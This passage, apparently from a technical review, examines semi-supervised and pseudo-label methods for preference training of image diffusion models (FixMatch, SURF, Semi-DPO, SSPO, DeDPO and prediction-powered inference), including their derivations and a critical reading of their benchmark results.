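2. For every pair in the unlabelled pool, predict which image a person would prefer.
3. Keep the confident predictions and turn each into a pseudo-label of 0 or 1.
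4. Retrain the model on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the retrained model, until another round no longer improves accuracy on held-out human labels.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, fold these steps into one continuous training run for photographs sorted by category. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probabilities for photograph $x$, $a(x)$ a lightly altered copy (mirrored or shifted a little) and $A(x)$ a heavily distorted one. A batch contains $N$ labelled photographs $x_i$ with categories $y_i$, and $\mu N$ unlabelled ones $u_j$. The loss is

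$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(y_i,\, p(a(x_i))\big) + \frac{\lambda}{\mu N}\sum_{j=1}^{\mu N} \mathbb{1}\big(\max q_j \ge \tau\big)\, H\big(\hat q_j,\, p(A(u_j))\big), \qquad q_j = p(a(u_j))$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy and $\hat q_j$ puts all the probability on the model's top category. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the top probability reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so uncertain photographs drop out of the sum. Sohn and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\lambda$ to 1, and used seven unlabelled photographs for each labelled one. More photographs pass the threshold as training proceeds, so the influence of the unlabelled pool grows even though $\lambda$ is fixed.

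The model labels the lightly distorted copy of an image but trains on the heavily distorted one. If it already gives a category a probability of 0.95, training on the lightly distorted copy teaches it almost nothing, because the loss is only 0.05. The heavily distorted copy is harder to classify, so the model can still learn from it. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 49.8% for an older pseudo-labelling method that did not use a second copy and 5.1% for FixMatch.

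For preference pairs, the categories become the two possible winners and the probability becomes $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. Write $\ell(m, z)$ for the classification loss of Diffusion-DPO and $\hat\theta$ for the earlier copy of the model that supplies the labels. Then

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\, \ell(m_\theta, z) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\, \mathbb{1}\big(|m_{\hat\theta}| \ge \kappa\big)\, \ell(m_\theta, \hat z), \qquad \kappa = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

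A threshold of 0.95 on the probability corresponds to a margin of 2.94, and a threshold of 0.99 to a margin of 4.60.

The recipe's use of altered copies doesn't carry over cleanly to preferences. A distorted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing a picture's colours or covering part of it can change whether people like it. Pham and colleagues therefore use different noise levels instead, so the model labels a pair at one timestep and trains on it at another. They also found that self-training worked even without this step.

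Pseudo-labelling is also difficult because people disagree about which image is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an accurate predictor should give a close pair a probability near 50%, however many labels it was trained on. A confidence threshold therefore mostly keeps pairs in which one image is clearly better. High confidence on nearly every pair is more likely a sign of confirmation bias than of good training.

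### Pseudo-labels in robot control and image categories

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied thresholded pseudo-labels to preferences in reinforcement learning. A teacher compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from the choices. The agent's stored experience supplies as many unlabelled pairs as needed. SURF keeps a pseudo-label only if the reward model's confidence exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. It also crops the clips slightly in time, on the assumption that a small shift won't change which clip the teacher prefers.

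With a few hundred comparisons, SURF reached a success rate of nearly 100% on a robotic manipulation task, against about 50% for the same learning method without it. However, a program labelled those comparisons using the clips' true rewards, so the labels contained no mistakes or differences of taste. A 0.99 threshold is much easier to justify in that setting than when people choose between pictures.

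Dual pseudo training applied pseudo-labelling to image generation by training a diffusion model on category labels from a classifier. In one version, *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (You, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear classifier to self-supervised features with as few as one labelled photograph per ImageNet category, then used it to label all 1.28 million training photographs.

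You et al. measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The generator scored 3.08 with one human label per category and 2.52 with two, while a generator of the same family scored 2.29 with every true label. Yet many of the pseudo-labels must have been wrong, because the classifier in the one-label setting was right only about 56% of the time. Adding generated pictures to its training raised its accuracy by 2.8 points to 59.0%.

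FID can look good despite such errors because it pools all the categories. A realistic penguin generated when an ostrich was requested hardly affects it. Category errors also do fairly little harm, since a misassigned photograph usually joins a group of similar-looking ones. A wrong preference label is more harmful because it reverses the direction of the update.

### Where a preference pseudo-label can come from

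The generator's own implicit margin requires no other model and improves during training. However, it is zero before the first human labels, and its errors feed back into the generator.

Pairs of images can be labelled from the start with an image-text score such as CLIP's, by marking the image that matches the prompt better as preferred. However, this score captures only part of what people like.

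A developer can also show the prompt and both images to a general vision-language model and ask which image is better. The instructions can state the criterion in words, such as "judge faithfulness to the prompt before style". Pham and colleagues collect such labels once, before preference training starts, so the labels do not change as the generator changes. A developer can show each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discard the pair if the model chooses a different image. This removes errors caused by image order but does not correct any consistent difference between the model's choices and people's.

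Reward models such as PickScore predict preferences better because they have learned from very large numbers of human choices, which is also why Pham and colleagues leave them out of their label-sparse experiments. A vote among several scorers can cancel errors that they don't share, but it cancels fewer when the scorers are similar. Image scorers tend to be related. For example, PickScore is a retrained CLIP, and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small head on CLIP's features.

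Different scorers are also better at judging different qualities. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reproduces a comparison from the paper that introduced the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). People judged pairs of images overall and on three separate qualities, and the table shows each scorer's agreement with those judgements.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Match to prompt | Detail |
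|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| HPS v2 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

CLIP is good at judging how well an image matches its prompt, and the aesthetics predictor is good at judging how it looks. None of the first five is very good at judging detail, so even a unanimous vote among them is weak evidence about detail.

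### Semi-DPO and conflicting labels

Semi-DPO, the method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, uses the same five scorers. It starts from the premise that one label often has to cover several qualities. Suppose image A has the better composition, image B has the better texture, and a person chooses A. Diffusion-DPO then makes A more likely relative to B in every respect, including A's worse texture.

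The paper expresses this in terms of gradients. At one denoising step, let $d$ be the gradient of the winner's log-probability minus the gradient of the loser's. Training moves the weights by $f d$, where $f$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the label. For one quality, such as texture, the ideal direction is $d$ if the winner has the better texture and $-d$ if the loser does. The inner product of this update and the ideal direction is therefore $f\|d\|^2$ for pairs that agree with the label and $-f\|d\|^2$ for pairs that conflict with it.

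Let $p_a$ and $p_c$ be the shares of agreeing and conflicting pairs, and $g_a$ and $g_c$ the average sizes of $f\|d\|^2$ in the two groups. The group averages are then $g_a$ and $-g_c$, and the spread between them alone gives

$$\text{Var} \;\ge\; p_a\, p_c\, (g_a + g_c)^2$$

If 80% of pairs agree, 20% conflict and both averages are 1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is at least 0.8.

The inequality is correct, but it shows only that conflicting pairs make the updates noisier. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that training therefore oscillates and ends with a worse result. In the example, the average update still improves texture, and Semi-DPO's batches of 512 pairs would average out much of the noise. Discarding conflicting labels can also lose information about trade-offs, since someone who picks A despite its flat texture has shown that composition mattered more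 to them in that pair.

To find pairs without such conflicts, the first stage of Semi-DPO keeps a pair from Pick-a-Pic v2 only if all five scorers agree with the person's choice. That leaves 176,999 of 851,293 pairs, or about 21%. If the scorers had the overall accuracies in the table and made independent errors, about 12% of pairs would pass. The excess probably reflects the scorers' common ancestry and PickScore's training on choices made in the same web app.

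Semi-DPO uses 173,007 clean pairs as the labelled set and holds out the other 3,992 clean pairs for testing. The remaining 674,294 pairs form the "unlabelled" pool, although people have judged all of them. The generator first trains on the clean pairs alone. It then labels the pool using its own margin, retrains on the clean pairs and the confident pseudo-labels, and repeats these two steps once.

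### Labels that vary with the denoising step

Semi-DPO gives a pair of images a separate pseudo-label at each noise level. The margin may favour image A at high noise, where the model determines composition, but image B at low noise, where it determines texture. The two labels then train the model to follow A's composition and B's texture, which a single label per pair could not do.

Pham and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption when they use noise levels as altered copies of a pair, because a label from one level has to hold at another. It therefore matters whether a change of sign between levels reflects a real difference in quality or just an error. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* doesn't settle this, since its experiments include no version of Semi-DPO with one pseudo-label per pair.

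Semi-DPO also varies the threshold by timestep. It divides the 1,000 timesteps into ten bands and at first keeps the most confident fifth of the pairs in each band. On the held-out clean pairs, the margin gave the right winner 72% to 73% of the time at low noise, 69% at timestep 650 and 59% at timestep 950, when the model determines composition. Semi-DPO then raises the threshold wherever accuracy is below 70%.

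Those accuracies are probably too optimistic for the pool, because a person and five scorers all agreed on the test pairs, whereas at least one scorer disagreed with the person on every pair in the pool. The thresholds also depend on almost 4,000 human labels that a developer with a small budget might want to use for training.

### What two rounds of self-training achieved

The table shows average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) over the course of training, using the same set of prompts throughout. Round 0 is the model trained only on the clean pairs. ImageReward and PickScore were in the five-scorer committee used to choose those pairs, but MPS was not.

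| Grader | Original SD1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.139 | 0.339 | 0.569 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| PickScore | 20.86 | 21.31 | 21.49 | 21.89 | 21.95 |
| MPS | 12.21 | 12.74 | 13.04 | 13.50 | 13.51 |

A rise in ImageReward or PickScore is weak evidence of improvement, because both helped to choose the images the model learned to imitate. MPS is stronger evidence, and it also rose. Training on a fifth of the pairs already beat Diffusion-DPO's released model, and the first round of pseudo-labels added another 0.46 points. The second round added almost nothing. Rounds 0 and 1 together took about 132 GPU hours, compared with 192 for standard Diffusion-DPO.

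It is less certain that the pseudo-labels caused the improvement in round 1. Round 0 ran for 1,600 steps, and round 1 ran for another 4,000 at a tenth of the learning rate, with the clean pairs still in the loss. The paper doesn't report a run with 4,000 extra steps on the clean pairs alone, which would separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of longer training.

MPS is also a model trained on human preferences, so it may score some images much as the committee does. GenEval is less similar to the committee because it checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. On SD1.5, Semi-DPO had an overall GenEval score of 47.31, compared with 43.00 for Diffusion-DPO. The largest gain was on prompts with two objects, where the score rose from 39.90 to 49.75.

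On SDXL, a larger generator, the overall difference was 58.41 to 58.02, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. T2I-CompBench++, which tests combinations of attributes and relations between objects, gives a mixed picture for the same generator:

| T2I-CompBench++ on SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
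| Two-dimensional position | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| Three-dimensional position | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Number of objects | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Semi-DPO is behind on the first five measures and ahead on the last three. It is furthest behind on texture, one of the qualities that the step-by-step labels should help with. The MPS results on SDXL are also mixed. Semi-DPO's average is higher on two sets of prompts and lower on the third (11.63 against 11.79). Even PickScore, a committee member, scored Semi-DPO's picture higher than Diffusion-DPO's in only 42% to 45% of comparisons on SDXL.

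Overall, the method clearly improved the weaker generator and roughly matched Diffusion-DPO on the stronger one. The paper has no human comparison of the final images, so all the evidence that people would prefer them is indirect.

### Whether Semi-DPO saves labels

The abstract of *Learning from Noisy Preferences* claims better alignment "without requiring additional human annotation". The method needed no new labels, but it started with 851,293 human labels and used all of them to decide which pairs were clean. It avoided reward models only during training, because it applied the committee beforehand. Three of the five committee members, PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, were themselves trained on large collections of human preferences.

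The dependence on those three members may be smaller than it looks. The researchers also tried a committee of only CLIP and the aesthetics predictor, neither of which learned from preference pairs, though the aesthetics predictor did learn from people's ratings of pictures. After round 0, training with this smaller committee gave an MPS score of 12.89, compared with 13.04 for all five members and 12.21 for the original generator, so it kept about four fifths of the improvement. Two scorers also let more pairs through than five do, so the runs differ in the amount of data as well as its quality.

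Both committees need the person's choice, because a pair counts as clean only if the scorers agree with that choice. A developer could drop this requirement and accept any pair on which all the scorers agree. The labels would then come from the committee and would contain any errors the scorers share.

The second stage is more promising as a way to save labels, because it trains on the generator's margin instead of the human label for each pair in the pool. A proper test would start with a few thousand randomly chosen human-labelled pairs, hide all the other labels, and use no scorer trained on large preference sets. Semi-DPO's result doesn't predict the outcome of such a test, because its labelled set was large and unusually easy.

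### Labelling single items as good or bad

Semi-DPO still needs a pool of pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) labels single items instead. It studies language models, where a developer often has many prompts with only one answer each. Its method, SSPO, gives each answer a reward based on the model's average log-probability per token, then labels the answer good if the reward is above a threshold $\delta$ and bad if it is below.

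A theorem, published with the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, states when such a threshold exists. Take $n$ labelled pairs. Let the rewards of the losing answers have mean $\mu_l$ and those of the winning answers a higher mean $\mu_w$, with tails no heavier than those of normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_w$. The chance that a given losing reward exceeds its mean by more than $t_1$ is at most $\exp(-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2)$, and a similar bound with $t_2$ holds for a winning reward that falls below its mean. Adding these chances over all the pairs gives the condition

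$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

If this holds and $\mu_l + t_1 \le \mu_w - t_2$, any threshold between those two values separates every losing answer in the labelled set from every winning one, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

The condition is demanding. If there are 611 pairs, as in the smaller labelled set of the main experiment, and both standard deviations are 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, then $t_1$ and $t_2$ must each be about 4.5, so the two means must lie about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem therefore describes a model that already tells good answers from bad almost perfectly, and it covers only the labelled answers. Lee and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation. In practice, they estimate the two reward distributions from the labelled set, let them overlap, and choose the threshold that minimises the expected share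 of mislabelled answers.

Training starts with all the weight on the human-labelled pairs and gradually shifts it to the pool of single answers. With 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers, the pairs' weight can fall to 2.9%. The language model Mistral 7B, trained this way with 611 pairs, reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo judges answers. The best rival method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. For Llama 3 8B, the method had no advantage over the best rival with 611 pairs (14.8% against 14.9%), but it did with 6,113.

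Some of that improvement may have little to do with preferences. The pool contained polished answers, and most of the rival methods did not train on it. In one example from the paper, SSPO's model picked up a list of materials and numbered steps from such an answer. A toy experiment also suggests that something besides preferences contributed. When the researchers randomly swapped half of the labels in a set of ten pairs, so that the labels carried almost no information, SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy. With 100 such pairs it reached only 56.3%. Something other than the labels, perhaps the model's pretraining or the pool, must explain the accuracy with ten pairs.

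For images, a single threshold would work only if scores were comparable across prompts. Preference training doesn't ensure this, because it compares images only within a prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score that is high for "a bowl of fruit" might be low for "a crowded market at night". Diffusion models also lack a quick-to-compute equivalent of the log-probability per token. The denoising improvement $r_t$ could be used instead, but its typical size varies with the timestep, so the threshold would have to vary too.

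The pool would also have to resemble the labelled set. If people had judged only generated pictures and the pool held web photographs, the threshold might separate generated pictures from photographs instead of good images from bad.

Even then, the scores of images people prefer and images they reject may overlap too much for a single threshold to separate them. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the scorer picks the preferred image in 70% of pairs, about as often as PickScore does. If the two scores in a pair are unrelated or tend to rise and fall together, the means are at most 0.74 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold mislabels at least 36% of the images.

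## Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

An annotator model that mislabels a third of the image pairs can still be useful if a developer can measure its errors. The developer runs the annotator on the pairs that people have judged, compares the two sets of labels, and uses the difference to correct training on the rest. DeDPO, which Pham and colleagues published in February 2026, applies this idea to Diffusion-DPO.

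### Why simple mixing is biased

Take $n_l$ labelled pairs with human labels $z$ and $n_u$ unlabelled pairs with pseudo-labels $\hat g$ between 0 and 1. The naive approach treats both kinds of label as true:

$$L_{\text{naive}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_l + n_u}\Big(\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(m_\theta, z) + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(m_\theta, \hat g)\Big)$$

The classification loss can also be written as $\ell(m, z) = \log(1 + e^m) - z\,m$, which is linear in the label. Training on many similar pairs with different labels is therefore the same as training on their average label.

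Suppose people prefer $x^1$ in 60% of pairs of a certain kind, and the annotator gives all of them a pseudo-label of 0.8. With 1,250 labelled and 3,750 unlabelled pairs, the average label is $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.75$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows for label noise in general that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the average label. The generator therefore learns a margin of 1.10, whereas human labels alone would give 0.41. If the pseudo-label were 0.2, the average would be 0.30 and the generator would learn the wrong preference.

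Enlarging the pool pulls the average further towards the annotator. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, prove that in some cases the bias never disappears, however many pairs of both kinds there are. (Pham and colleagues write the naive loss as the sum of two separate averages, so human and machine labels count equally. That limits the annotator's influence, but the bias remains.)

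### The debiased loss

DeDPO first applies the pseudo-label loss to every pair, including the ones people have judged. On the judged pairs, it then adds the loss with the human label and subtracts the loss with the pseudo-label:

$$L_{\text{DeDPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_l + n_u}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(m_\theta, \hat g) + \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(\ell(m_\theta, z) - \ell(m_\theta, \hat g)\big)$$

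To see that this is unbiased, let $H(\theta)$ be the expected loss on a random pair with its human label and $A(\theta)$ the expected loss with its pseudo-label. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\text{first term}] &= A(\theta) \\
\mathbb{E}[\text{second term}] &= H(\theta) - A(\theta) \\
\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{DeDPO}}(\theta)] &= A(\theta) + H(\theta) - A(\theta) = H(\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

The proof requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pool, but it assumes nothing about the annotator's quality. If the labelled pairs are easier than the rest, the annotator's average loss on them isn't $A(\theta)$ and the two terms don't cancel. The clean pairs in Semi-DPO would fail this condition because a committee of scorers chose them for being uncontroversial.

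When the labelled set differs from the pool in a known way, a developer can weight each labelled pair by how common such pairs are in the pool relative to the labelled set. Zhu and colleagues give a loss that does this, although the ratio printed in their paper is inverted. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adds a similar correction to DPO for cases where different generators produced the human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs. Pham and colleagues tried weights that vary from pair to pair and found little gain, so they draw the labelled pairs at random.

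### How the correction adds noise

Because the loss is linear in the label, its three parts combine into one ordinary loss with a new target for each pair. An unlabelled pair keeps its pseudo-label as the target. A labelled pair gets

$$\hat w = \hat g + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat g)$$

With 1,250 labelled and 3,750 unlabelled pairs, the multiplier is 4. If the pseudo-label is 0.8 and the person preferred $x^0$, so that $z = 0$, the target is $0.8 + 4(0 - 0.8) = -2.4$. If the person preferred $x^1$, the target is $0.8 + 4(1 - 0.8) = 1.6$.

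The labelled targets fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability, but the average over all targets is correct. In the earlier example, people prefer $x^1$ in 60% of the pairs, so the labelled targets average $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.4 \times (-2.4) = 0$. Labelled pairs make up a quarter of the data and the others have a target of 0.8, so the overall average is $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, which matches the 60% of pairs in which people prefer $x^1$.

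The correction increases variance. When the margin is zero, a pair's pull on the margin is proportional to the distance between the pair's target and 0.5. That distance is 0.5 for an ordinary human label of 0 and 2.9 for a target of −2.4, which therefore pulls almost six times as hard. As a result, a few unusual judgements among the 1,250 can move the generator a long way.

If a target is outside the range from 0 to 1, there is also no margin that minimises the pair's loss. With a target of −2.4, the loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative. Similar pairs in the pool normally limit how negative the margin becomes, but a network large enough to memorise individual pairs could keep lowering the loss on the labelled ones.

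Zhu and colleagues used the same loss to classify photographs and found it unstable in early trials, so they started with pseudo-labels only and gradually increased the weight of the correction. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet with a fifth of the labels, their method was 5.5 points more accurate than naive mixing. On a version with a twelfth as many photographs, the two methods were nearly equal (13.5% against 13.9% with a fifth of the labels). Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there partly to having too few human labels to compute the correction well.

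### Doubly robust estimation and prediction-powered inference

The correction comes from the statistics of missing data, which has two standard ways to handle a missing answer. One is to fill it in with a prediction, which gives wrong results if the predictions are biased. The other is to give the known answers more weight so that they also represent the missing ones. If people judged 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, for example, each judgement counts four times. This equal weighting gives wrong results if some kinds of pair were more likely to be judged than others. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods and gives the right answer in the long run if either the predictions or the weights are correct. In DeDPO, the developer chooses which pairs people judge, so they know the weights.

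*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the same idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate an average, the method takes the mean prediction over the unlabelled data and subtracts the mean error on the labelled data. Suppose a machine annotator rates 70% of a large pool of images as acceptable, and a check against human labels shows that this rate is eight percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 62%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

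A corrected estimate can still be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L_{\text{human}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{unlabelled}}(\theta) - L_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{labelled}}(\theta)\big)$$

Each $L$ is an average over the pairs named. The loss is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the pseudo-labels. DeDPO uses $\lambda = n_u/(n_l + n_u)$, which is 0.75 for 1,250 labelled and 3,750 unlabelled pairs. The $\lambda$ that gives the lowest variance depends on how closely the pseudo-labels track the human ones, and a developer can estimate it from the labelled set.

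The variance formula in *PPI++* shows how much a machine annotator helps. The table applies it to the simplest task, estimating the average of labels that are 0 or 1 equally often. Each entry is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the machine annotator.

| Annotator's agreement with people | DeDPO's weight, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 714 | 1,250 |
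| 80% | 1,471 | 1,712 |
| 90% | 2,273 | 2,404 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With DeDPO's weight, the annotator must agree with people on more than 75% of pairs to help, whatever the size of the pool. An annotator that guesses at random adds noise equivalent to losing more than 500 of the 1,250 human labels. At the best $\lambda$, an annotator with 80% agreement and an unlimited pool would make the 1,250 human labels as useful as at most 1,953.

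These figures are for pseudo-labels of exactly 0 or 1. Calibrated probabilities would avoid the harm, because an uninformative annotator would give every pair 0.5 and its contribution would largely cancel out of the correction. A developer who asks a vision-language model for a yes-or-no answer doesn't avoid the harm in this way.

Training a generator is much more complicated than estimating an average, but the comparison is reasonable early in training, because all margins are then near zero and each pair's label affects its update in roughly the same way.

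### The convergence theorem

Pham and colleagues also bound how far the trained model ends up from the best one. Let $m_{\hat\theta}$ be the learned margin, $m^*$ the best possible margin and $g^*$ the true probability that a person prefers $x^1$. With high probability,

$$\|m_{\hat\theta} - m^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{n_l + n_u}\right) + O\!\left(\|\hat g - g^*\|_4^4\right)$$

The fourth power makes moderate annotator errors almost harmless. An error of 0.1 contributes only 0.0001, the same as $1/(n_l + n_u)$ for 10,000 pairs. An annotator could therefore improve much more slowly than the generator without holding it back.

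In the proof, however, the annotator's error is always multiplied by the error in the estimated labelling weights. A developer who picked the labelled pairs at random knows those weights exactly, so the product is zero and the second term disappears. The annotator's mistakes then matter only through the noise they add, which is included in the first term's constant.

That constant can become large. The appendix states the theorem for the general case, where a developer has to estimate the labelling weights, which may vary from pair to pair. None of the theorem's four assumptions sets a minimum labelled share. If people judge 1,250 pairs and the pool grows to 98,750, the multiplier in the correction rises from 4 to 80. The correction still averages over the same 1,250 pairs, so its noise stays roughly the same as the pool grows. The error can therefore plausibly shrink in proportion to $1/(n_l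 + n_u)$ only if the number of human labels grows in proportion to the pool.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They bound the gradient of the loss at the ideal parameters, a gradient that would be zero with unlimited data. With $d$ parameters, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n_l}$, and it improves to $\sqrt{d/(n_l + n_u)}$ only if every pseudo-label is correct.

The theorem also requires the annotator to have learned from different data than the generator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of the statistical methods, gives the same condition. Self-training violates it. If the annotator is an earlier copy of the generator that has already fitted the labelled pairs, its pseudo-labels for those pairs match the human labels, and every correction $z - \hat g$ is close to zero. The annotator then looks accurate on the pairs the developer checks, but its errors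 on the pool go uncorrected.

A developer can split the labelled set, using one half to train the annotator and the other to correct it. Pham and colleagues warn that this noticeably weakens both models when labels are scarce. Cross-fitting wastes less of the labelled data. The developer divides the 1,250 pairs into five groups, trains an annotator on four, labels the fifth with it, and repeats this for each group. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a method for annotators trained on the labelled data itself and found it consistently more powerful than splitting off part of the labels. For DeDPO, cross-fitting would mean fine-tuning several copies of the generator. Pham and colleagues prefer to use a pretrained vision-language model as the annotator, since it has not seen the human labels.

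### Results with a quarter of the human labels

The main experiments use two sets of 5,000 pairs. The automated filter of Yang, Kim and colleagues selected one, FiFA-5K, and the other comes from HPDv2. Each run keeps 1,250 human labels and replaces the other 3,750 with labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. The table shows the average PickScore on 1,632 test prompts.

| Training labels | SD1.5, FiFA-5K | SDXL, FiFA-5K | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
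|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, naive | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA-5K, DeDPO matches training on all the human labels. Naive mixing does worse than training on the 1,250 human labels alone on SD1.5 and slightly better on SDXL. HPDv2 is a weak test, since quadrupling the human labels changes the score by at most 0.05. Naive mixing beats DeDPO there on SD1.5.

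All of these gaps are small. Under the Bradley-Terry model behind PickScore, DeDPO's lead of 0.15 over the 1,250 human labels means a person would prefer its image about 54% of the time. Pham and colleagues repeated the test 15 times with different random seeds, and DeDPO's scores on SD1.5 varied by only about 0.008, so random variation in image generation doesn't explain a gap of 0.15. But the repeats appear to be new test runs of the same trained models. If so, they don't show how much the result depends on which 1,250 pairs had human labels.

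Growing the pool made little difference to DeDPO. With about 1,250 human labels and SD1.5 throughout, the scores were:

| Qwen-labelled pairs | Naive mixing | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| about 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| about 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| about 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

Naive mixing peaks at the second size and then declines, which is consistent with the annotator's bias gradually outweighing the human labels. The larger pools probably also contain poorer pairs, since the filter had already picked the best 5,000. DeDPO stays almost flat, avoiding the decline but gaining very little from 95,000 extra pairs, which fits the argument that the human labels set the limit.

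More human labels didn't help either. In another series, the whole set grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, with a quarter labelled by humans. DeDPO scored 21.91 with 1,250 human labels and 21.87 with 25,000. The number of human labels therefore probably didn't limit the score in these experiments, and testing the claim that DeDPO replaces three quarters of them would require an experiment in which more labels clearly help.

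DeDPO did much better when Gemini 2.5 Flash, another vision-language model, judged the images. Gemini compared SDXL images for 200 prompts and chose DeDPO's over those from the model trained on all the human labels in about 57% of cases. It chose the other model's images in 27% to 31% of cases, and the rest were ties. But PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetics predictor gave the two models almost identical scores.

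Gemini may simply favour the same kinds of images as Qwen. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen was stricter than people about whether an image matched the requested art style, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even if it ignored part of the prompt. A model trained partly on Qwen's labels could score higher with another vision-language model without producing images that people like more. Automatic scorers and Gemini did all the grading, so the results don't rule this out.

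### Why chance-level labels seemed to help

Pham and colleagues checked their annotators on held-out pairs. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of them and CLIP on about 50%, no better than a coin flip. By the variance calculation above, DeDPO with CLIP's labels should do slightly worse than the 1,250 human labels alone. In three of four settings it did about the same or slightly worse:

| Setting | 1,250 human labels | Adding CLIP labels, naive | Adding CLIP labels, DeDPO |
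|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA-5K | 21.76 | 21.46 | 21.90 |
| SDXL, FiFA-5K | 22.57 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.53 | 21.60 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.45 | 22.44 |

The exception is SD1.5 on FiFA-5K, where CLIP's useless labels appear to have helped as much as Qwen's. Naive mixing with the same labels lowered the score to 21.46, so the gain is hard to explain by PickScore, a retrained CLIP, favouring the same images as CLIP.

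Overfitting is a more likely cause. The SD1.5 runs lasted 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, so a run on 1,250 pairs would repeat each pair about 100 times. Random labels on the pool average 0.5, so the loss on those pairs is lowest when the margin is zero. This discourages large margins, much as a penalty against overfitting would. SDXL trained for only 100 steps at a fifth of the learning rate, which leaves less overfitting to prevent. On HPDv2, however, SD1.5 did no better with 5,000 human labels than with 1,250, so overfitting to the smaller set probably did little harm there.

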